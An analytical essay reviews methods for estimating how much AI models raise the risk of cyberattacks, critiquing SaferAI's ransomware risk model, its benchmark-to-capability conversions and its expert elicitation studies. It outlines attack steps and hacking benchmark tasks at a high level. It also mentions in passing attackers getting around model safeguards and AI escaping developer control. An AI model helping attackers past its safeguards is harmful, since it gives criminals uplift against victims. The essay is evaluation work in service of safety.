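Suppose investigators have records of 100 attacks, of which 20 succeeded and 80 failed. The apparent success rate is 20%. If half of all failures went unrecorded, there were 160 failures, and the true rate is 20 out of 180, or about 11%. If only a tenth of failures were recorded, the true rate is 20 out of 820, or 2.4%.

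This error also makes the uplift from AI look too small. Suppose attackers with an AI model succeed in 25% of attempts. An analyst who estimates a 20% success rate without AI would conclude that the model makes attackers 1.25 times as likely to succeed. They are actually about 2.3 times as likely to succeed, because the true rate without AI is 11%.

Victims also hide successful attacks to protect their reputation. If they hid half of the successes in this example, the true numbers would be 40 successes and 160 failures, and the success rate would be 20% after all. The analyst would estimate the chance of success correctly but count only half of the attacks. Missing records therefore distort the rate only when the share missing differs between successes and failures.

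Other statistics count far too many attempts. One of the team's sources reports 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. Spread over 3,000 criminals, that would be about 160,000 attempts each, so the source probably counted single e-mails or scans. Surveys are hard to reconcile too. Sophos found that about 57% of small and medium-sized companies had been hit by ransomware in a year, while a British government survey found that only 43% of businesses had noticed any kind of breach or attack.

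Estimating each step from the victim's defences avoids some of these problems but not all, because the experts who judge the steps learned from the same incomplete record. Companies usually call in investigators after an attack has at least partly succeeded, so investigators have seen few attempts that failed at the first step.

### Testing a reviewer with false numbers

One cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline model, and the team usually accepted the expert's suggested changes. To test whether such a review catches mistakes, Murray, Barrett and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities in one model. They wrote a matching justification for each false number and sent the model to the reviewer. He knew it might contain deliberate errors, but not where they were.

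| Step | Original | Falsified | Reviewer's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 50% | 85% | "Probably a little high", perhaps 60% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 90% | Also "a little high" |
| Collection | 90% | 25% | Didn't expect this step to be a significant obstacle |

He objected to all three, each time in the direction of the original value. This is good evidence that he read the justifications critically and would probably notice a large error in a single step. Checking only the final result would have been less effective, because the false values partly cancel out and would have lowered the overall chance of success only from 6.4% to 3.9%.

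The test doesn't show that the original numbers were right. The reviewer and the team may share the same mistaken beliefs, especially if they read the same industry reports. The warning probably made him more suspicious than he would be in an ordinary review. The published log covers only the three falsified steps. If he also called most of the nine genuine values a little high, his objections to the false ones would mean much less.

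His response to the execution step may also show anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. He suggested 60%, which lies between the false 85% and the original 50%. That may have been his independent judgment, or he may have started from 85% and not moved far enough. A reviewer who receives a finished model, with a number and a plausible reason for every step, is likely to stay closer to its numbers than if he had to estimate them himself.

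The team could test this by asking some experts to estimate the steps before they see any figures, and comparing their answers with those of experts who reviewed the finished model. Using several independent reviewers instead of one would also show how much qualified people disagree.

### Starting from historical worms

Another way to build a baseline is to start with a few past disasters and ask what made them possible. Halstead and Righetti (2026) do this for GovAI in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. A worm is a malicious program that spreads between computers by itself. Halstead and Righetti study worms that destroy or encrypt data, and their main cases are WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017. They estimate the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya.

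Both worms relied on tools developed by the US National Security Agency. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked these tools in April 2017, and attackers had used them for both worms within two months. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the main obstacle is an "elite exploit", code that takes over widely used software with high privileges and without any action by the victim. They also observe that lone hackers regularly released large worms between 1998 and 2005. Better security has since made this much harder, so they expect many people to try again if AI makes it easier.

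The two cases support the claim about the obstacle well, because worms followed so soon after the tools became available. They are weaker evidence of how often such worms occur, because both depended on the same leak and so are closer to one event than to two. Their combined damage of $11 billion averages $1.1 billion a year over ten years and half that over twenty, and an analyst can't tell from the cases which period to use. The damage could also have been much greater. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that stopped it after seven hours, and Halstead and Righetti think the worst versions of these attacks could have cost around $100 billion.

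They therefore combined the history with a survey of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. From July 2025 to January 2026, 17 to 21 people answered each round. For a risk model, respondents estimated how many attackers are able to release such a worm, how many are willing to, and how much damage it would do. They also estimated the overall risk directly, in case the model left something out.

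The respondents compared two situations. In the baseline, AI doesn't improve further. In the other, a study finds that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits in three months of full-time work, and anyone can download the AI without safeguards. In the risk model, the extra damage from the first major worm is roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. In the direct estimates, the median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion of damage in 2026 was roughly three times as high as in the baseline. Median expected damage from all such worms was two to five times as high, at tens of billions of dollars.

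Halstead and Righetti describe these figures as order-of-magnitude guides, because the sample was small and the evidence fragmentary. The respondents broadly agreed on the size of the total risk but disagreed about how willing states are to release worms and how capable mid-level attackers are. Their agreement on the total is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had read an earlier version of the report before answering and, like SaferAI's reviewer, may have stayed close to what they had seen.

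The survey offers a rough check on one of SaferAI's numbers. Respondents estimated that there are 100 to 1,000 attackers at the OC3 level, which includes well-known criminal groups. SaferAI's figure of 200 ten-person ransomware groups falls within that range, but the range is wide enough to include almost any other plausible guess.

### Attacks that have never happened

Uplift is often easiest to understand as a ratio, such as "three times the damage", but a ratio can't be calculated when the baseline is zero. The baseline is zero for scenarios in which an AI system escapes its developers' control, because they can't happen without AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with a baseline works differently for these scenarios. An analyst can instead report the estimated harm, all of which is due to AI.

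More often, an attack could have happened but never has, such as a cyberattack that leaves 100 million people without power for a week. A record of zero attacks then sets an upper limit on the baseline, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues point out for biological weapons, where there have been no recent attacks. If a kind of attack happened once every ten years on average, the chance of going 30 years without one would be about 5%. After 30 years without an attack, a much higher rate is therefore hard to believe, but an analyst can't tell from the record whether the true rate is one attack in 50 years or one in 5,000.

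Ratios are unreliable when the baseline risk is very small but not zero. Suppose experts agree that with a new AI model the attack would happen once every ten years. If the baseline is once in 100 years, the model makes the attack ten times as frequent. If the baseline is once in 1,000 years, the factor is 100. The added risk hardly changes, at 0.09 attacks a year in the first case and 0.099 in the second. If each attack costs $10 billion, the extra damage is $900 million or $990 million a year. For rare attacks, the difference is therefore a better measure than the ratio, and an analyst can estimate it without settling exactly how small the baseline is.

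A zero probability at a single step causes a similar problem. If an attacker has no chance of writing the necessary exploit, his chance of completing the attack is also zero, and no multiplier will raise it. The analyst has to directly estimate his chance with AI.

### When attackers already use AI

AI systems gave some attackers meaningful help in 2025, so nobody can now observe what cybercrime would be like without them. SaferAI's baseline already mixes periods, with figures on LockBit that go back to 2020 and some data on ransoms and attacks from 2025.

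If recent data already include attacks helped by AI, an analyst can easily count that help twice. Suppose attackers succeeded in 5% of attempts before AI, and existing AI tools have raised this to 6%. Experts expect a new model to make attackers 1.5 times as successful as they were without AI, which would raise their success rate to 7.5%. An analyst who mistakes the current 6% for the rate without AI will multiply it by 1.5 and get 9%.

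Keeping an old baseline avoids this mistake but ignores everything else that has changed. For example, the average ransom LockBit's affiliates obtained fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to about $5,000 in 2025, after police disrupted the business. An analyst who compared new attacks with the old LockBit figures could conclude that AI had made criminals less successful. To use the older data, the analyst would have to estimate how police action, better backups and victims' growing reluctance to pay would have affected criminals' success without AI. This estimate involves more guesswork the older the baseline is.

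The alternative is to use the present as the baseline, as Halstead and Righetti did when they asked respondents to assume no further improvements in AI. Analysts can observe the present, but this baseline soon becomes outdated. When the survey began, the leading models were good at finding flaws but weak at writing exploits. Halstead and Righetti report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which appeared in 2026, was dramatically better at writing exploits.

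A moving baseline can also hide a large total increase. If three successive models each raise the damage by 40%, it ends up at more than 2.7 times its original level, but comparing each model only with the one before would show an increase of just 40% each time.

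## Turning benchmark results into a capability level

Once an analyst has baseline figures for the ransomware group, they can ask experts how much a particular AI model would raise them. The experts need a short description of what the model can do. A list of solved tasks is too detailed, because forty tasks allow about a trillion combinations of solved and unsolved, and nobody can estimate the chance of a break-in for each.

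SaferAI therefore reduces a model's results to a capability level. This is the hardest task that SaferAI assumes the model solves reliably, together with all easier ones. Murray, Barrett and colleagues define "reliably" as more than nine times out of ten, and they assume that the model mostly fails at anything harder. To find the level, an analyst chooses a benchmark, orders its tasks by difficulty and works out which is the hardest the model solves reliably.

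### Choosing a benchmark

Other kinds of evidence can come closer to a real attack. In red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful behaviour out of a model, and in an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with the model and without it. Both are expensive, and their results apply to one model, which a newer one soon replaces. Murray, Barrett and colleagues chose benchmarks because anyone can run them cheaply on each new model. They looked for these qualities:

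- The benchmark is unsaturated, so the best models still fail many tasks and scores can tell models apart.
- The tasks need skills that matter for a step of the attack.
- The tasks are realistic and substantial. An expert can't infer much about a break-in from thousands of multiple-choice questions.
- Scoring is consistent. If another AI model grades the answers, replacing the grader changes what a score means.
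- Someone can rank the tasks by difficulty.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues also wanted benchmarks that other researchers had accepted, which they judged by citations and leaderboards. They reviewed 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most, often for using multiple-choice questions or AI graders. They chose Cybench and BountyBench.

Some of these criteria work against each other. A popular benchmark is more likely to end up in models' training data. A fixed set of tasks keeps old and new scores comparable, but it can't get harder as models improve, so a benchmark that is unsaturated when an analyst chooses it may soon become saturated.

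### What the two benchmarks contain

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four hacking competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The tasks cover areas such as cryptography, web security and the analysis of unfamiliar programs. In one task, "MOTP", a website requires a password and several one-time codes. The solver finds the password in the site's files, then gets past the codes by exploiting an error in how the program compares values.

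The team also divided tasks into smaller questions, such as which file contains the password. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 10% of the whole tasks on its own but scored 47% on the smaller questions. In the ransomware example, the group's members can do the parts that a model can't, so the share of whole tasks solved may understate how useful the model is to them.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 flaws in 25 real software systems, which the team rebuilt for testing. Bug bounty programmes had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485 for these flaws. Each flaw has three tasks. In Detect, the model gets the code and has to find a flaw and write an attack that uses it. In Exploit, it gets a report describing the flaw and only has to write the attack. In Patch, it has to repair the software.

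For example, a flaw in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, let users delete other customers' projects because Lunary never checked who owned them. Adding one condition to a database command fixed it. A grading program marks a Detect attempt by running the model's attack on the flawed software and on repaired copies. If the attack works on the flawed version but fails on a repaired one, it must depend on the flaw that the repair removed.

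OpenAI's o3 model, running in the company's coding tool Codex, solved 12.5% of the Detect tasks, 47.5% of the Exploit tasks and 90% of the Patch tasks. SaferAI uses only the results on the Detect tasks, which it considers the hardest and most relevant to its risk models. That choice is debatable for the ransomware example, because the ransomware group looks for companies that haven't fixed a known flaw and doesn't need to discover a new one. The Exploit tasks are closer to its work, and the best AI system in the 2025 tests solved 67.5% of them. The Detect tasks leave more room to tell future models apart, but they are harder than what the group has to do.

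### Which benchmark informs which step

SaferAI assigned one of the two benchmarks to each risk factor that it wanted experts to re-estimate:

| Risk factor or step | Benchmark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | BountyBench | Includes attacks on internet-facing software |
| Execution | BountyBench | The model runs commands in a realistic system |
| Privilege escalation | BountyBench | Some tasks require it |
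| Number of attackers, attempts per attacker | BountyBench | Both probably depend on the early steps |
| Lateral movement | Cybench | A few tasks involve several servers |
| Impact (encryption) | Cybench | Includes cryptography |
| Impact (extortion), ransom | Cybench | Good encryption may strengthen the group's position |
| Recovery cost | Cybench | Strong encryption makes data harder to recover |

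The top of the table is more convincing than the bottom. Murray, Quarks and colleagues acknowledge that neither benchmark fits lateral movement well and that the size of the ransom may have little to do with either benchmark. The link through encryption is especially weak in this scenario because the group gets its ransomware from a larger criminal business, so it doesn't have to design the encryption.

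SaferAI uses the two benchmarks even for steps that depend on social engineering (deceiving people), which neither benchmark tests. It assumes that a model's hacking skill gives some indication of its other abilities. A model trained mainly to write code could therefore get a high capability level without being any more persuasive than its predecessor.

Using several benchmarks for one step would help, but with five levels on each of two benchmarks, an expert would have to consider 25 combinations instead of five levels. SaferAI thinks its reliance on only two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of its approach. It is working on adding other evidence, including reports of real incidents and results from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model attempts a whole attack.

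### Ranking tasks by difficulty

Cybench measures a task's difficulty by its first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team in the competition needed. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In 2024, first solve time was a good predictor of which tasks models could solve. Without hints, the eight models that Zhang, Perry and colleagues tested solved 73% of the tasks with first solve times of up to 11 minutes, counting a task as solved if any model solved it, and none of the tasks with longer times.

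A long solve time can also mean that a task is tedious. The best team might need three hours to decode hundreds of short messages, and also three hours to notice a subtle error in an encryption scheme. A model that can write a short program may finish the decoding in seconds but never notice the error. The hardest Cybench task, "Robust CBC", is like the second task. It requires several insights about cryptography, and no model solved it even with hints about the method.

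First solve times also depend on which teams entered. Each one is the fastest team's time, and the four competitions attracted different teams, so tasks with the same first solve time may differ in difficulty from one competition to another.

BountyBench has no solve times, and the reward is a poor guide to difficulty, so SaferAI had a language model rank the tasks in four ways. The model gave each task a difficulty score, estimated how long a person would need, repeatedly picked the easiest task left on the list, and repeatedly picked the hardest. SaferAI then merged the four rankings with a Borda count, which adds up each task's places in the rankings. A task in places 3, 5, 4 and 8 gets 20 points, so it counts as harder than a task with 15 points.

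Merging the rankings evens out random differences between them, but it can't correct a mistake the language model makes every time, such as overrating flaws with alarming descriptions. SaferAI checked the order by having human experts rank tasks too, and Murray, Barrett and colleagues report a high correlation between the two rankings. This is good evidence that the order matches what experts expect to be difficult, but different tasks may be difficult for an AI model.

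### From five solved tasks to level 14

SaferAI's ranking of BountyBench has 47 tasks, from 1 for the easiest to 47 for the hardest. The best result it knew of in 2025 was that of o3 in Codex, which had solved five Detect tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. To convert this into a level, Murray, Quarks and colleagues added up the ranks:

3 + 5 + 29 + 35 + 41 = 113

They then asked how far a model would get if it solved the tasks in order from the easiest and reached the same total. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding task 15 would bring the sum to 120, which is more than the model's total. They therefore put the model at level 14 and credited it with tasks 1 to 14.

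The model had solved only two of those 14 tasks, so the method counts 12 failed tasks as solved. It also leaves out three harder tasks that the model solved. A simple count of solved tasks would put the model at level 5.

The argument for adding ranks is that solving task 41 shows more ability than solving task 5, and a count of solved tasks ignores this difference. But adding ranks can never put the level below the count, only above it, because five different ranks add up to at least 15, the sum of 1 to 5. For example, a model that solved only task 47 would reach level 9.

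The difference affects the risk estimate because SaferAI asked for estimates at only ten of the 47 levels, using the tasks ranked 1, 3, 14, 16, 31, 37, 40, 42, 44 and 47. It uses the estimate for the hardest of these tasks that the model's level reaches. Level 14 just reaches task 14, a flaw in the machine-learning software Paddle, while level 5 reaches only as far as task 3. If the model had failed a single hard task, task 41, the sum would have been 72 and the level 11, so SaferAI would have used the estimate for task 3.

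The five solved tasks also cast doubt on whether the ranking reflects what was difficult for this model. If it did, most of them should have been among the easier tasks. Their average rank is 22.6, close to the 24 expected for five tasks drawn at random from the 47. Five successes are too few to reject the ranking, but they don't support it.

SaferAI's risk model accepts either a single level or a probability for each level, so an analyst could give task 3 and task 14 equal weight and let the final estimate reflect the doubt. This would be more honest than choosing one of them when the evidence is this thin.

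The published conversion also appears inconsistent. The human experts considered only five of the ten tasks, so SaferAI needed the hardest of those five within level 14. Murray, Quarks and colleagues chose a flaw in LibreChat, a chat program, and gave its rank as 13, but their table of selected tasks lists it as 16, above the level-14 cut-off.

The full ranking contains five LibreChat flaws, so the authors may have confused two of them. Task 13 lets an attacker crash the program, and task 16 lets an attacker delete files. The table lists the file-deletion flaw as the one the experts considered. If that is correct, SaferAI's rule leads to task 3, and the estimate based on human experts assumes a more capable model than it should. If the experts saw task 13 instead, the conversion is right and the error is in the table.

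### Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Cybench

For Cybench, Murray, Quarks and colleagues used results that Anthropic had published for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. These results were less detailed, so the team couldn't add up ranks. Anthropic had run 37 tasks, and the model solved 55% of them, or about 20. (Elsewhere in their paper, the team puts the score at about 60%.) Cybench's online collection contains 42 tasks, two more than the original Cybench paper lists. The team assumed that the model would have failed the five tasks Anthropic didn't run, which gave a score of 20 out of 42, or 48%.

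Anthropic also reported results by difficulty. The model solved 99% of the Easy tasks, with first solve times under 21 minutes, 50% of the Medium tasks, up to 90 minutes, and 14% of the Hard ones. SaferAI tried three conversions. Again, human experts had considered five tasks, and language models playing the part of experts had considered ten:

| Tasks credited to the model | Level for human estimates | Level for language-model estimates |
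|---|---|---|
| The 20 easiest | Primary Knowledge (11 minutes) | Labyrinth Linguist (43 minutes) |
| All Easy tasks | Primary Knowledge (11 minutes) | Primary Knowledge (11 minutes) |
| All Easy and half of the Medium tasks | Primary Knowledge (11 minutes) | Labyrinth Linguist (43 minutes) |

The results agree partly because of how the comparison was set up, though Murray, Quarks and colleagues call them almost perfectly consistent. Crediting the model with the 20 easiest tasks is the same as crediting it with the 13 Easy tasks and seven of the 15 Medium ones. The human estimates agree in all three rows because the experts saw no task between the 11th and the 24th in order of difficulty, so any level in between gives the same estimate.

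SaferAI chose Labyrinth Linguist for the language-model estimates. The definition of a capability level points to Primary Knowledge instead, because a level should include only tasks that the model solves more than 90% of the time, and only the Easy group meets that standard.

SaferAI also used different rules to convert the two benchmark scores, counting solved tasks for Cybench and adding ranks for BountyBench. Counting solved tasks for BountyBench too would have lowered its level from task 14 to task 3. An analyst who wants to compare levels across benchmarks should apply the same rule to each, which requires developers to publish results for individual tasks.

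### How testing conditions change the score

The score also depends on how many attempts the testers allow. BountyBench counts a task as solved if the model succeeds in any of up to three attempts. A model that succeeds in 30% of single attempts will solve a task at least once in three attempts 66% of the time. Murray, Quarks and colleagues acknowledge that this scoring rule makes the model look somewhat better than it should.

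The realistic number of attempts depends on the step. A group that studies a copy of a program on its own computers can let a model try a hundred times without anyone noticing, but inside a company's network, the first failed attempt may set off an alarm.

A model also needs a scaffold, the software that runs its commands, shows it the results and keeps track of its work. In BountyBench, o3 solved 12.5% of the Detect tasks with Codex as its scaffold and none with the researchers' own. The same model would therefore be at level 14 with Codex and have no level with the other scaffold. More tools don't always raise a model's score. When Zhang, Perry and colleagues gave models a fuller command-line interface, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on Cybench rose from 17.5% to 20%, while GPT-4o's fell from 17.5% to 10%.

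Murray, Papadatos and colleagues cite a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute ran five models on Cybench using its own scaffold. Every model reliably solved at least 11 of the 14 tasks with first solve times of up to 32 minutes. One of them, GPT-4o, hadn't solved any task with a first solve time above 11 minutes when it used the original scaffold without hints.

Refusals lower scores too. In Codex, o3 refused on safety grounds 14% of the time. SaferAI's scenarios assume that attackers have got around a model's safeguards, so a test that counts refusals as failures underestimates what those attackers could do.

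A small computing budget also limits what benchmark results can show. In the original Cybench tests, a model could take only 15 steps per task and could see only the last three. That may be enough for a puzzle that takes people ten minutes, but the results are weak evidence of whether a model could solve one that takes them a day. Criminals who expect a large ransom can spend more on computing than these tests did.

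Zhang, Ji and colleagues show one way more spending could help. When they told the models what type of weakness to look for, the total value of the flaws found rose from $9,700 to $18,705. The standard catalogue has fewer than 1,000 types, so an attacker without this hint could have a model try each one.

A benchmark is contaminated if its tasks or solutions were in a model's training data. This can make the model look more capable than it is, because it may remember answers instead of working them out. On another set of hacking tasks, researchers at New York University found that Claude 3 beat the median human score in the 2022 finals of a competition but scored no points in the 2023 finals, which took place after the model's training data ended.

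Most of the models tested on Cybench in 2024 were unlikely to have seen the answers in training, because nearly all the tasks they solved came out after their training data ended. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved the most tasks without hints. Its training data ran until April 2024, so Zhang, Perry and colleagues found it difficult to tell whether contamination had helped it. In BountyBench, flaws worth $7,920 of the $9,700 became public only after the models' training data ended. But developers may have trained newer models on material from both benchmarks, even by accident, because Cybench's tasks and solutions have been public since 2024 and BountyBench's flaws since 2025 at the latest.

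### Saturation

The easier parts of both benchmarks were close to saturation in 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 99% of Cybench's Easy tasks and o3 repaired 90% of BountyBench's flaws. Models had much more room to improve on the harder parts, where they solved 14% of Cybench's Hard tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench's Detect tasks.

These results are at least a year old, so they don't establish whether either benchmark is saturated in October 2026. Halstead and Righetti observe that Claude Mythos was dramatically better than earlier models at writing exploits, which suggests that scores have risen a lot. Before using either benchmark for a current model, an analyst would need recent results for individual tasks, along with the number of attempts, the scaffold and the budget. A near-perfect score could come from contamination rather than capability, but in either case the benchmark would no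 longer distinguish between the best models.

Once a model reaches the highest level, every better model gets the same level and therefore the same risk estimate. A model can reach the highest level on Cybench without solving every task. The hardest task that SaferAI selected, "Randsubware", is 38th of 42 in difficulty, so a model that solves it gets the same level whether or not it can also solve Robust CBC.

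BountyBench lets testers make a task harder by giving the model less information about the flaw. SaferAI already uses the version with no information, so once models solve most of those tasks, testers will have to add new flaws to make the benchmark harder. Zhang, Ji and colleagues report that adding a system or a task can take tens of hours of manual work.

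## Estimating the chance of success at a step

An analyst who knows a model's capability level still has to estimate what the ransomware group could do with it, such as how often the group would get its malware to run or gain administrator rights. An uplift study would be the most direct way to measure this, but it can't cover a model that doesn't exist yet, and nobody could run a realistic one for a foreign intelligence service attacking a defence company. SaferAI therefore uses expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical estimates from experts.

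### The IDEA protocol

If experts meet to agree on a number, the result may depend on who speaks first. The Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, avoids this by having them answer separately and in writing. A facilitator sends them an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and they revise their answers until they converge. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that three rounds typically take three to four months. A 1990 risk assessment of five American nuclear plants needed several hundred experts and took years.

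SaferAI uses a variant called IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate":

1. Each expert studies the material and makes an estimate alone, with a short written reason.
2. The experts see one another's estimates and discuss them.
3. Each expert makes a final estimate, which may be the same as before.
4. The analyst combines the final estimates mathematically.

The experts use the discussion to share evidence and to check whether they all understood the question the same way. Anyone who still disagrees afterwards keeps their own estimate, which counts as much as the others.

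In the full version of the protocol, an expert gives four numbers for each question: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two bounds. For example, an expert's best guess might be that a model would raise the ransomware group's chance of running its malware from 50% to 65%. They might then give bounds of 50% and 80%, with 70% confidence that the true value lies between them.

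Many surveys ask for a range at a fixed confidence level, such as 90%, and people tend to make that range too narrow. Murray, Quarks and colleagues follow IDEA in letting experts choose the bounds first and then say how confident they are that the true value lies between them, which is supposed to reduce this error. The analyst can then widen a range given with 70% confidence to compare it with one given with 90%.

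### The question about the hardest task

SaferAI first tried this approach in a pilot study published in March 2025. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues showed experts one benchmark task at a time and asked them to estimate "the probability of success of the malicious actor in creating malware using the LLM" (large language model). The experts had to answer "assuming that this specific task is the hardest task that the LLM can solve".

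To answer, an expert first has to infer the model's general ability from the task, since a model that can solve "Unbreakable" can presumably do many things that nobody has tested. Murray, Barrett and colleagues encourage experts to think about these broader abilities instead of the particular skill the task tests. The expert then has to infer the criminals' chance of success against a real company from the model's ability. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues use the term "inference gap" for the distance between what a test measures and what it implies about a real attack.

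The question omitted details that participants in the pilot wanted, including how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and how well the criminals could use a language model. It also left unclear whether the model solved the task every time or only once, and how many attempts it needed. SaferAI's later nine-out-of-ten rule settled part of this.

The question is also ambiguous because it covers only creating malware, while the step in the risk model is developing and deploying it. If the group writes a working program but the company's antivirus software blocks it, one expert could count that as a success and another as a failure.

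### The pilot study

In the pilot's scenario, a criminal group sends carefully targeted phishing emails to a large American company in the S&P 500. The group then installs malware, spreads through the network, and steals data or money or demands a ransom. The experts estimated the chance of success only for the malware step, and they had to assume that the phishing had worked and that the group had full use of the model. Professional forecasters in another study had put the chance of success without a model at 25%, and the experts saw this figure before they answered.

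Murray, Papadatos and colleagues invited twenty experts in AI and cybersecurity, and eleven accepted. Two of the eleven couldn't attend and two left after the first hour, so seven completed all the questions. The researchers then excluded two people who had misunderstood the question. The published answers come from seven people for the two easiest tasks and five for the three hardest.

The two-hour workshop took place online. The organisers split the participants into two groups, separating people from the same organisation. For each task, participants had seven and a half minutes to read a description and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it within their group, and two and a half minutes to revise it. They gave a single probability each time, without bounds.

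In choosing the five Cybench tasks, the researchers looked for ones that had more to do with attack than defence, were related to making malware, and ranged from easy to very hard. The individual final estimates give these averages:

| Task | First solve time | What the solver does | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | Finds hidden text in a malicious script | 28% | 27% | 28% |
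| Network Tools | 42 minutes | Takes over a program by overfilling its memory | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | Gets past a filter on typed commands | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | Escapes from a restricted Python environment | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | Gets commands past a website's firewall | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues concluded that the models of the time, such as GPT-4o and o1, raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. These models reliably solved most tasks with first solve times of up to 32 minutes, which puts them between the first two rows of the table. For a model that saturates Cybench, they estimated a chance of 40% to 65%. They defined saturation as solving Frog WAF, although four Cybench tasks have longer solve times.

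The range of 40% to 65% comes from only five people, none of whom gave a final estimate within it. The three members of group A answered 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two remaining members of group B both answered 38%. The range expresses uncertainty about the average of the two groups' estimates, so an analyst who used it in a risk model would give the most weight to values that no expert chose. It would be better to calculate the risk separately with each group's figures and report both results.

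### Why the two groups disagreed

Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would give them abilities they lack. Its members also thought the hardest exercises came close to real work. One pointed out that in Frog WAF the solver can't see the program's source code and has to deal with several interacting systems. Another had seen fairly good attackers work hard to avoid this kind of firewall.

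Group B argued that an exercise isolates one technical problem, while making malware for a real attack involves many connected problems, so a model could solve every exercise and still be little help with the whole operation. The group also thought that few criminals know how to use a language model effectively. One member said they could not solve Just Another Pickle Jail in four hours, but still put the criminals' chance of success at only 33% because building tools around a language model is hard.

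Groups A and B disagree largely about why criminals fail. At a baseline success rate of 25%, criminals fail in 75 out of 100 attempts. Group A's average implies that a model able to solve Frog WAF would prevent 47 of those failures, and group B's implies that it would prevent 13. If most failures happen because the criminals can't write good enough code, group A is probably closer to the truth. If most happen because security software catches the malware, or because the code doesn't work on the victim's systems, which group is closer depends on whether the model can also help with those problems, and the exercises contain little evidence of that.

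Part of group B's case is out of date. Criminals no longer have to build their own tools around a model, because companies sell ready-made software for this, such as OpenAI's Codex. The argument about messy operations is stronger, and it applies well to the ransomware example. The ransomware group rents its program, so it needs a model less to write the program than to get it running on a computer that may have software to detect it.

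The groups disagreed most about the hardest exercises, so harder ones of the same kind wouldn't settle the question. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues recommend uplift studies and other tests that resemble the real attack more closely. They also suggest combining tests with different weaknesses and studying why experts disagree about whether a test is valid.

### Discussion and the order of the tasks

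The discussions helped catch misunderstandings. For the easiest task, one member of group B first answered 75%, three times the baseline, for a model that could do little more than read a malicious script. After five minutes of discussion, that member lowered the answer to 30%.

But discussion also made the estimates within each group more alike. In group B, the two people who answered every question gave the same final estimates as each other for the three hardest tasks: 30%, 33% and 38%. One of them wrote that the discussion of Frog WAF had persuaded them to think more about whether the exercise resembled a real network and less about how hard it was. In group A, one member raised an estimate for Just Another Pickle Jail from 40% to 55% after hearing from two colleagues who had started at 55% and 60%.

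The estimates within a group are therefore not independent, and the five final answers are closer to two opinions than to five. The difference between the groups can't come only from discussing each task, because the first estimates for Network Tools already averaged 43% in group A and 27% in group B. But both groups had discussed the easiest task by then. The organisers could have mixed the groups after each task to see whether people kept their opinions when they changed groups.

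Some participants also noticed an upward bias in their own answers. They saw the tasks in order of increasing difficulty and felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. Someone who has just answered 33% may anchor on that figure and raise it, even if the new task gives little reason to. These small increases add up over five tasks, so they most affect the estimate for the most capable model.

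Some increase is correct, because each model in the questions can also solve all the easier tasks, and more ability shouldn't reduce the criminals' chance of success. This makes it hard to tell from the answers how much of the increase is bias. Group B's averages rose by one to five points with each task, which could reflect careful judgement or a habit of adding a little each time.

Two of the three people in group A who answered every question broke the pattern. They gave a lower final estimate for Unbreakable than for Network Tools, although Unbreakable's first solve time is about three times as long. One explained that Unbreakable was more tedious than creative and that much had already been written about such tricks. This is a reasonable opinion of the exercise, but the question was about a model that can solve Unbreakable, and that model can solve Network Tools as well. These experts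 seem to have judged how useful each task was by itself. An organiser could reduce both problems by showing the tasks in random order and listing, next to each one, everything else the model can do.

### Nine experts on the ransomware example

For the ransomware attack on a small company, Murray, Quarks and colleagues ran a longer study. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. The experts made their estimates in their own time, discussed them in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and then revised them. This time they gave bounds and confidence levels as well as best guesses.

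In each round, the experts had to estimate ten risk factors at five capability levels and give written reasons for all 50 sets of estimates. Murray, Barrett and colleagues estimate that one risk model takes up to a month of part-time work.

To save effort, SaferAI didn't ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. In this scenario, that excluded discovery, collection, command and control, and exfiltration. Each has little room to improve, but their baseline values multiply to 59%, so a model that made all four certain to succeed would raise the overall chance of success by a factor of 1.7. The study could not detect this increase.

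The other steps have more room, but the baseline limits how far each one can rise:

| Step | Baseline | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% | 1.7 times |
| Execution | 50% | 2 times |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 1.4 times |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 1.5 times |
| Impact (encryption) | 80% | 1.25 times |

If all five became certain, the overall chance of success would be about nine times as high, rising from 6.4% to 59%. Experts' estimates must stay within these limits however much they disagree about AI, but there is no such limit on the number of attackers, the number of attempts or the cost of an attack. If one expert expects a model to increase the number of ransomware groups from 10 to 12 and another expects 60, that difference alone makes their estimates of the harm differ by a factor of five.

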